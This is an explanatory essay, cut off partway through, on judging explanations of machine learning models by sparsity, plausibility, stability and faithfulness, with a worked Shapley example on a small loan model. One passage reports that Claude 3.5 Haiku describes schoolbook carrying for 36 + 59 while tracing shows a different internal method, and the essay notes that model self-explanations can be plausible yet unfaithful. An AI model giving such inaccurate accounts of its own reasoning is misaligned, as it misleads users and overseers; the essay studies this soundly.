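# How to judge explanations of machine learning models: sparsity, plausibility, stability, faithfulness and use

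## Explanations of models and the properties they are judged by

An explanation of a machine learning model is a statement, list of scores, example or diagram offered as an account of why the model behaves as it does. People need explanations because, for most modern systems, nobody writes the rules that turn an input into an output. A training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and people can rarely tell from the final numbers why the model produced a particular output. The field that studies this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI.

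A doctor may want an explanation to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want one to find the fault behind a wrong prediction. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must by law give the applicant the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as a demand that the explanation be true of the model. An explanation can be false of the model even when it is short and makes sense, which are the qualities its defenders often cite.

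### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method of this kind. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To get the weights, LIME makes many copies of the input with some features missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear model to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, another feature attribution method. SHAP's numbers must add up to the difference between the model's output and a base value, which is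 the expected output when none of the features are known.

A rationale is a subset of the input presented as what mattered, without numerical scores. For the flu patient, it might consist of the words "sneeze" and "headache". A common way to get one is to compute an attribution and keep only the top few features. A lender's list of principal reasons has the form of a rationale.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that such a change is sufficient but not necessary. Either a better-paid job or a smaller debt might be enough, and the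 applicant would want to know which is easiest for them to achieve. Counterfactuals can also suggest conclusions that may not hold for a complex model. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank learns that $14,000 would be enough for approval. She plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year for two years. By then her age and income will have changed, and the explanation does not guarantee that the model will approve her.

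Some models are simple enough to read directly. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the value used for comparison. Lundberg and Lee hold that a simple model is its own best explanation, and Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified. Their example is attention, the weights that many language models use to combine information from different words. Researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

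Other explanations describe what happens inside a network. An internal feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have matched to a concept, and a circuit is a subset of the network's components that they think produces a particular behaviour. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's language model, Claude, is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". The researchers found internal features for "Dallas is in Texas" and then for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step contributed to the answer.

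Finally, one can ask a language model why it gave an answer and take the reply as the explanation. This takes almost no effort, and the reply is fluent and easy to follow.

### Four properties, and a case where they come apart

Sparsity is how few features, terms or parts an explanation uses. LIME enforces it by setting a fixed limit on the number of words or image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that if hundreds of features contribute to a prediction, a complete list of weights will not help anybody understand it.

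Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with human intuition about the right reasons. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024), who study educational software, give an example of an implausible explanation: a model supposedly predicts that a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. If two loan applications differ by a few dollars of income and the model treats them alike, their explanations should be nearly the same. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) surveyed the published definitions and found "stability" and "robustness" used for the same property, and some terms used for several different quantities.

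Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's "true reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues define it by the model's behaviour on a particular input. Nobody can observe a reasoning process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, using methods that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will not match the model on some inputs.

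An explanation can be plausible to its reader without being faithful to the model, as an example from addition shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59. When a user asks how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation is brief, and anyone who learned addition at school will find it convincing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the activity inside the model and reports two paths running in parallel. One computes the rough size of the sum, the other computes its last digit exactly, and the two combine into the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and can introduce artefacts, so the two-path explanation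 also needs testing.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such mismatches: a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. The explanation can still carry information about the model's behaviour, even if it misdescribes the mechanism. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models explained their own answers, and other models used the explanations to predict how the first models would behave. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

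Methods that look inside the network also have this problem. Natural language autoencoders are trained to put a model's internal activity into words. One such description might be that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a reader may find an account like this convincing even if it misrepresents what the model is doing.

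An implausible explanation can reveal a flaw in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation showed that the classifier would fail outside this dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg see more danger in explanations that are plausible but misdescribe the model. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge wrongly takes for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this possibly the worst case of all.

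### A loan model small enough to check

It is easier to judge an explanation when the model's whole working is in view. The following credit model, adapted from an example by Shanklin and colleagues, fits on one line. It uses four adverse factors: a short credit history (H), high utilisation (U), which means that the applicant already uses much of their available credit, delinquency (D), a record of late payment, and inquiries (I), recent requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit file. Each factor equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will fail to repay:

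score = base + 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·I

A short history and high utilisation raise the score by 4 only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 whatever else is true. The applicant has all four factors. The reference applicant, whose values stand in for "removed" features, has none. The gap between their scores is therefore 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. (The numbers suit arithmetic better than banking, since a gap of 9.5 in log-odds multiplies the odds of default by more than 13,000.)

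The shares of the 9.5 due to delinquency and inquiries are easy to assign, but the 4 belongs to two factors jointly. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, faced the same problem when they designed a method for writing denial notices. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, they solved it with Shapley values, a rule from 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

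The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each factor is assigned the amount by which its switch raises the score. The calculation repeats this for every possible order of the factors, which is 24 orders for four factors, and averages the amounts for each factor.

| Order of switching | H | U | D | I | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
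| H, U, D, I | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| U, D, H, I | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| D, H, I, U | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Switching H adds 4 if U has already been switched and nothing otherwise. U comes before H in 12 of the 24 orders, so the average for H is (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2. U also averages 2, by the same reasoning. D adds 3 and I adds 2.5 in every order.

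For n factors, the general formula for the Shapley value of factor k is

φ(k) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ score(S with k) − score(S) ]

where S runs over every set of factors that leaves out k, |S| is the number of factors in S, and score(S) is the score when only the factors in S have the applicant's values. For H, the bracket on the right equals 4 when S contains U and 0 otherwise. The sets {U}, {U, D} and {U, I} each have weight 2/24 and {U, D, I} has weight 6/24. These weights sum to one half, and half of 4 is 2.

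Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three properties together: the values add up to the total, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. This is a strong argument for using Shapley values if one wants to divide the total among the features. But switching a single feature never changes the score by 2, so neither of the two 2s is an effect that anyone could observe. Removing either H or U from the applicant lowers the score by the full 4, and adding either one alone to the reference applicant leaves the score unchanged.

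The division also depends on the reference applicant. If the reference applicant had high utilisation but a long credit history, the gap would still be 9.5, but H would receive 4 and U nothing, even though the model and the applicant being explained are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that none is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report the reference along with the scores.

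### Levels of evaluation, and an order among the properties

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote that researchers often judged explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". The paper proposed three levels of evaluation to replace that standard.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the loan model, an experimenter could count how many errors credit officers catch when they review actual refusals with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. These studies are slow and expensive, but they directly measure whether the explanations help users do the task.

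In human-grounded evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or name a change that would alter the output (counterfactual simulation). The loan attribution would mislead some participants in forward simulation. Given the values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 and a new applicant whose only adverse factor is a short history, a participant who treats the values as additive will predict a rise of 2, but the model gives 0.

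Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy, such as the number of features in the explanation, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. Researchers who report a sparser explanation as a better one are assuming that such experiments have already been done for sparsity.

Pinto and Paquette connect these levels to the four properties by arranging the properties in a hierarchy, with usefulness to the person who receives the explanation at the top. They argue that a useful explanation must reach some minimum of both faithfulness and intelligibility, which is how well its audience can understand it. Plausibility is a prerequisite of intelligibility, because people use their intuitions to make sense of an explanation. Faithfulness requires stability, because an explanation that varies between similar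 cases is unlikely to match the model's internal state. Sparsity enters the hierarchy only as a computed proxy for intelligibility.

In their view, a study of real users on real tasks can measure intelligibility but does not directly address faithfulness, whereas forward simulation gives evidence on both. Stability is perhaps the only property that computation alone can assess well. The hierarchy is a proposal they argue for rather than an experimental result. They also name a possible exception, which is that a badly overfitted model, one that has learned the noise in its training data, might have faithful explanations that are not very stable.

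## Stating what an explanation claims and what it is for

Testing an explanation requires knowing what it claims. "The model denied the loan because of delinquency" could mean that the applicant would have got the loan with a clean record, that delinquency counted for more than the other factors, or that the model penalises everyone who pays late. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Critics have argued for a decade that the field's vocabulary, starting with the word "interpretable", hides such differences.

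### The charge that "interpretable" names no single property

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed why researchers wanted interpretable models and what they thought made a model interpretable. Some wanted reason to trust a model, and others hoped to learn about causes in the world, to judge whether the model would work in new conditions, to give a decision-maker more information or to check for unfairness. Lipton found that, across these reasons, people ask for interpretability when test accuracy leaves out something they care about.

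The properties varied as much as the reasons. A model might count as interpretable because a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time, because each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or because its training procedure provably reaches a single solution. It might also count because people can extract useful information from it after training without knowing how it works, which is called post-hoc explanation. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed features has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can hold it in mind or say what each weight means. So whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on which property is meant. Even a weight with a clear label can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency.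 Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a definition, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and makes two arguments. The first is that without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can check whether a proposed technical property captures it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, says that one confusion involved is between explaining what caused a network's output and justifying that output. A person asked to justify an answer would not describe their neurons. The second argument is that interpretability is usually a means to some other end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that people who demand it mistake one possible solution for the problem. For instance, a lender worried about discrimination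 could compare refusal rates among equally creditworthy groups without explaining any decision.

Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call the second argument "too quick". They reply that understanding a model may be valuable in itself, and that interpretability may serve many purposes at once, as money does. Even if they are right, a person judging a particular explanation still needs to know which purpose it serves.

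Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers too often rely on intuition and appealing pictures instead of hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They show how to repair a hypothesis in stages, starting with the claim that "feature-selective" neurons, which respond strongly to one kind of thing, are the foundation of how a network functions. No result could refute this claim, because "foundation" is too vague to test. A better version is that if selectivity is important, researchers will find such neurons. This is testable, but finding the neurons would not show that the network relies on them.

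The third version specifies an intervention. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, disabling selective neurons should lower accuracy. The strongest version also predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. Disabling curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads the feature over many neurons. If so, removing the shared pattern should do more damage than disabling single neurons.

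Researchers once found a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. But Leavitt and Morcos cite later work in which disabling this "sentiment neuron" had minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research which intervenes on a network's internals now meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard more often. It adds that a refutable claim about a fault inside a model requires a stable internal unit, predictable effects from intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure.

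In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues criticize researchers for typically designing an algorithm first and then demonstrating it on selected datasets, without stating what conclusions its output supports. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues did not define which features LIME ought to highlight, so a feature counted as important if LIME highlighted it.

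In a small example from the paper, a model must predict Y from two features, X1 and X2, where X2 has no relation to Y and X1 = Y − X2. The best linear model is X1 + X2, which recovers Y exactly. It gives X2 the same weight as X1, 1, although X2 alone carries no information about Y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Age could be a suppressor in a medical model if a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

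Haufe and colleagues report that many popular methods, including LIME and common forms of SHAP, assign importance to suppressors. They conclude that these methods are unreliable for purposes such as finding the causes of a disease. Whether this is a fault in a particular attribution depends on what someone uses it to claim. If a tester edits X2 in the model's input and leaves X1 alone, the output changes by the same amount, so in that sense "the output depends on X2" is true. But if X2 changed in the world, X1 would move the opposite way and the output would stay the same. The claim "X2 is associated with Y" is false. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes the same distinction, saying that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

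People also need different information from an explanation. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, while a developer wants to know which features the model uses so that they can drop the rest. A non-zero weight on sex is enough for the developer to see that the model uses that feature, but the regulator still can't tell whether the model is exploiting the applicant's sex or using it to remove the influence of sex from other features. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that researchers start with users' needs, turn them into formal problems and only then design methods.

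In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to move on from explainable AI in its present form. Haufe is one of the nearly fifty authors, so the two critiques are not independent. They list 13 problems and find no agreement on whom explanations are for, what they should achieve or how to measure success. They argue that when a method explains an opaque model with a second, simpler one, the simpler model must be unfaithful or its faithfulness unknown. If it were completely faithful, the original would no longer be opaque and would need no explanation.

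This is a good argument against offering a simple model as a complete account of a complicated one, but it is much weaker against narrow claims. For example, "Removing delinquency lowers this applicant's score by 3" is exactly true of the loan model, although it leaves out most of the formula. Afroogh and colleagues also limit their criticism to post-hoc explanations meant to build users' trust, and accept that the same tools can help with debugging.

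### How often researchers define and test their claims

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out 617 papers mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The main contribution of 77% was a new method. Only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve. More than half (56%) claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to have run a study with users.

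These figures describe what papers claim, so the 56% includes any bad tests of faithfulness as well as good ones. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With an error rate of about one in eight, the 11% is rough, and the sample is too small to tell 75% accuracy from 95%. The 11% may also be too low, because the question about definitions covered only mathematical definitions of interpretability or explainability itself, and a paper that precisely defined some narrower task could have counted as a "no".

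The sample has limits too. The paper gives its period as 2023–2024, but its appendix includes ICLR 2025. Half the sampled papers claimed to be mainly about models people can read directly, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations, the paper's main target. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The second part of the study was a survey of 43 people who had worked with explanations. The main results concern the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Three of those eight were unsure whether the explanations were correct, and the other five expected them to be correct because they matched what they already believed, which treats plausibility as evidence of faithfulness.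 Fifteen respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, but a credit expert who knows why borrowers default may not know why a model refused one.

The survey had 34 respondents, so each accounts for about three percentage points. About 70% worked in academia and only six in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. Twenty-six respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. It is also hard to know how much weight to give these reports because so many respondents could not check an explanation's quality.

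### Replies to the charge

One reply is that a vague general term can cover precise goals. Beisbart and Räz accept that interpretability has several aspects and that people weigh them differently, but hold that whether an explanation properly addresses a given aspect is an objective matter. Counterfactual explanations, for example, have the precise goal of finding the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to be similarly exact about research on the internal workings of networks. Their definition admits only causal and falsifiable explanations of the model itself. This reply is convincing, but it defends only claims made with a stated goal, and stating the goal is most of what Lipton asked for.

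Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating explanations as statistics, which avoids having to settle what an explanation really is. A statistic reduces a complicated object to a few numbers, as the mean does for a dataset. A post-hoc explanation likewise takes a model f, a distribution of inputs D and a particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers F(f, D, x). SHAP values fit this description, as do error rates and measures of fairness. One then asks whether the statistic has an "interpretation", meaning that it formalises an intuitive question and that the link between the two is clear.

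It is clear which question a counterfactual explanation answers. Bordt and colleagues think this is unclear for many feature attributions. These methods are all meant to show which features are important, but they give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept, though one of them might still be the right formalisation. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof supports one formula, but it does not make clear which question that formula answers. A user who sees only the value 2 for a short credit history in the loan model cannot tell whether it is an average over the orders in which factors can be switched or the effect of removing that factor.

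A third reply is that methods may have to come before definitions. In deep learning, working systems came long before any theory of why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that rising accuracy on shared benchmarks gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which research on explanations lacks. The reply has some force for exploratory work. Researchers looking for structure in a network may not know what to define until they find something, and Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition as a source of hypotheses. But the reply does not help a lender who gives an applicant a finished explanation, because the lender should by then know what the explanation claims.

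### Writing a claim that a test could refute

Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a checklist for papers, which should include a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness suited to the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, admits that the team's own papers do not always meet the checklist and treats it as something to work towards. The exception is the item on refutable claims, where authors should consider removing any that are not easily falsifiable.

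The first two items also apply to a single explanation. Before testing one, write down:

1. The behaviour explained, which might be one decision, a score or a pattern over many cases.
2. The contrast, meaning the case used for comparison and exactly what changes between the two.
3. The scope, or the inputs for which the claim should hold.
4. The user.
5. The decision that the explanation should help this user make.
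6. The result that would refute the claim. Faithfulness tests can disagree, so name the test as well.

The loan model needs one more detail before this can work, because so far it has only a score. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose score is more than 6 above the reference applicant's. The applicant, with all four adverse factors, is 9.5 above and gets a refusal. "The model denied the loan because of delinquency" can then become any of these claims:

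| | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Without the delinquency, the model would have approved the loan | Delinquency affected the score more than any other factor | Delinquency always adds 3 to the score |
| Behaviour | The refusal | The score | The score |
| Contrast | The same applicant with D = 0 | The same applicant with each factor set to 0 in turn | The same person with D = 1 and D = 0 |
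| Scope | This applicant | This applicant | All eight combinations of H, U and I |
| User and decision | The applicant, deciding whether to wait for a clean record before reapplying | A compliance officer, choosing the reasons for the denial notice | An auditor, deciding whether the model treats late payers consistently |
| Refuting result | The model still refuses | Removing another factor lowers the score more | Any difference other than 3 |
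| Outcome | Refuted: the applicant is still 6.5 above | Refuted: removing H or U lowers the score by 4, removing D by 3 | Holds |

Delinquency had the largest Shapley value for this applicant, but anyone who took that as support for claim A would give the applicant bad advice. A clean payment record would not have secured the loan, but a longer credit history or lower utilisation would have, since either change alone brings the applicant down to 5.5 above the reference.

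Whether Claim B holds depends on the contrast. If the compliance officer instead starts from the reference applicant and adds one factor at a time, delinquency raises the score by 3, inquiries raise it by 2.5 and the other two leave it unchanged, so the claim holds. Both contrasts are reasonable. The officer should choose one before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily pick whichever supports the reason already on the notice.

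None of the three claims is about borrowers. Repayment records can show whether people who pay late default more often, but whether clearing the arrears would make this applicant a safer borrower is a question about causes. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) similarly sorts questions into those about the data, the model and a particular decision. Karimi argues that all of them have correct answers, which a true causal model of the relevant system would supply, though such a model is hard to obtain. The applicant needs some of this causal knowledge even to act on claim A. For example, paying off arrears with a credit card could raise utilisation, so D would not be the only factor to change. The model's output can also improve without the borrower becoming more likely to repay. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, and so their credit rating,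 by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

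## Measuring sparsity and simplicity

Sparsity is the easiest of the four properties to measure. Most measures of it use only the explanation, without running the model, so they cannot show whether the explanation is true. A denial notice that gives two reasons is sparser than one that gives four, regardless of which reasons the model used.

### Counting features, shares and rules

The simplest measure is the number of features with a non-zero score. All four features in the loan attribution (H 2, U 2, D 3, I 2.5) have non-zero scores, so its count is 4. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) leaves out negligible scores by counting only those above a threshold, set at 0.01. The threshold has to suit the scale of the scores. For the loan attribution, a threshold of 0.01 gives a count of 4, while 2.2 gives a count of 2. The paper's formula as written also ignores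 negative scores, so a factor that counted strongly in the applicant's favour would not be included unless one took absolute values first.

Suppose the lender's notice lists only the two largest scores, delinquency and inquiries. Together they cover 5.5 of the gap of 9.5, or 58%, but this percentage doesn't measure whether the two reasons decided the outcome. Removing the delinquency would not change the decision, as the test of claim A showed. Removing the inquiries would not change it either, because the applicant would still be 7 above the reference and the limit is 6. The notice therefore omits the two factors that would each have changed the decision if removed alone.

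Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a measure that does involve running the model. Their "effective complexity" is the smallest number of top-scoring features that, held at their actual values, keep the prediction within a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. A simplified version for the loan sets the other factors to the reference applicant's values and counts the top factors needed to keep the refusal. Delinquency alone gives 3, and adding inquiries (I) gives 5.5. Adding either H or U leaves the total at 5.5, because each has an effect only with the other, so the count is four. But H, U and I alone give 6.5, which is enough for a refusal, so the ranking by Shapley value misses a smaller sufficient set.

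Counts treat a score of 3 and a score of 0.02 alike once both pass the threshold. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead measure how evenly an attribution spreads its total. Each feature's share is the absolute value of its score divided by the sum of all the absolute values, and the complexity of the explanation is the entropy of the shares:

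complexity = − Σ share(i) × ln share(i)

The entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole total and ln d when d features have equal shares. The loan shares are 0.21, 0.21, 0.32 and 0.26, which contribute 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 1.37 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The maximum for four features is ln 4 = 1.39, so by this measure the attribution is about as complex as possible.

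The count and the entropy depend on the reference applicant as well as the model. If the reference applicant has high utilisation, which moves the whole 4 to H, the count falls to 3 and the entropy to 1.08. Entropy also ignores which features have the large shares. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one explanation attributes everything to the first of two features and another to the second. Both have the minimum complexity of 0, although they contradict each other. Bhatt and colleagues accept that an explanation with equal shares may be faithful, and object only that a user may find it too hard to understand.

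The usual measures for a rule list or decision tree are the number of rules, conditions or leaves. The loan model's score passes 6 only when H and U occur together with D or I, so two rules with six conditions in total reproduce its decisions exactly: refuse if H, U and D; refuse if H, U and I; otherwise approve. A tree that makes the same decisions has four splits and five leaves, so sizes are comparable only between explanations of the same form. A shorter list, "refuse if H and U", has two conditions and agrees with the model on 15 of the 16 possible applicants. "Approve everyone" has no conditions and agrees on 13, but it approves every applicant the model refuses.

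A long explanation may also be the right one. Dai and colleagues compared explanations between groups, defined by sex in two datasets and by race in a third. The average number of features in an explanation differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method. They do not treat this as a fault in itself, since a model may really use more features for one group than another. In that case, making the explanations equally long could make them less accurate.

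### The case for short explanations and simple models

Bhatt and colleagues prefer explanations with few features because people can take in only so much at once. Short explanations are also easier to check. With four yes-or-no factors, a tester can try all 16 possible applicants, but with twenty there are more than a million.

Rudin makes a stronger argument about models. If a lender can use a model with a handful of terms and lose no accuracy, the model is its own short explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the model. Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, how this view began. While working on New York's power grid, with records going back to the 1880s, Rudin first used a black-box model to find weak points, but its suggestions for repairs made no sense. Very simple models did better, because the power company's engineers could read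 them and point out faults in both the models and the data. Accuracy then rose well above what the black box had achieved.

Rudin now has mathematical results that support the general claim. When outcomes are noisy, as they are for loan defaults, reoffending and many medical problems, the data cannot support a very complicated pattern, so many different models fit about equally well. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A larger set is more likely to contain a simple model.

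The argument is persuasive for the kind of data Rudin has in mind, though the power-grid story is a single case told by the person who ran the project. It does not extend to tasks such as image recognition and language processing, where complex networks still tend to outperform simple models. It also does not justify a short explanation of a complicated model that a lender already uses. An equally accurate model with three terms may exist, but the lender used the complicated one to refuse the applicant.

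The Rashomon set also limits what a sparse model shows about the world. Rudin points out that a variable can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. A lender might have two equally accurate models, one that uses utilisation and one that uses total debt. The absence of total debt from the first model would not show that it is irrelevant to default. The lender would have to look across the whole set to find that out.

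### What people did with two features and with eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple models help the people who use them, in four experiments with 3,800 participants and preregistered hypotheses. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of them (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The researchers built the models to make the same predictions for nearly all the apartments shown, so that differences in behaviour would come from how the model looked.

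In the first experiment, with about 250 people in each group, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Sparsity made the model easier to simulate when people could see its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw eight weights guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The average error of these guesses differed by at most $129,000 between groups, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

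It helped much less with estimating prices. People followed the readable two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, even though following either would have improved their accuracy. The groups' average errors in estimating the real price differed by at most about $16,000, or roughly 1%.

The researchers also included an apartment that the model was bound to overprice. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, which brought its prediction to $1.5 million. Participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this prediction than those who could not, and the group with two visible weights averaged $1.48 million. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

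In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed half the participants a message pointing it out. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when they got no message, but there was no significant difference among those who got one.

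Showing people the model's weights made them worse at catching its errors, but the number of features had no strong effect either way, so the experiments don't show that sparsity itself does harm. They do show that people can be good at predicting a model's output and still fail to notice when it is wrong. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so credit officers with experience of unusual applications might do better.

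### Training for sparsity can produce the wrong features

In those experiments sparsity was a choice about presentation. In research on the internal workings of language models, it is often part of the training objective. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. In the basic version, training minimises

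‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |h(i)|

where x is the model's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, h(i) is the strength of feature i, and λ sets how heavily to penalise active features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards sparsity. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active features per input. At a given L0, they take the one with the lower error to be better.

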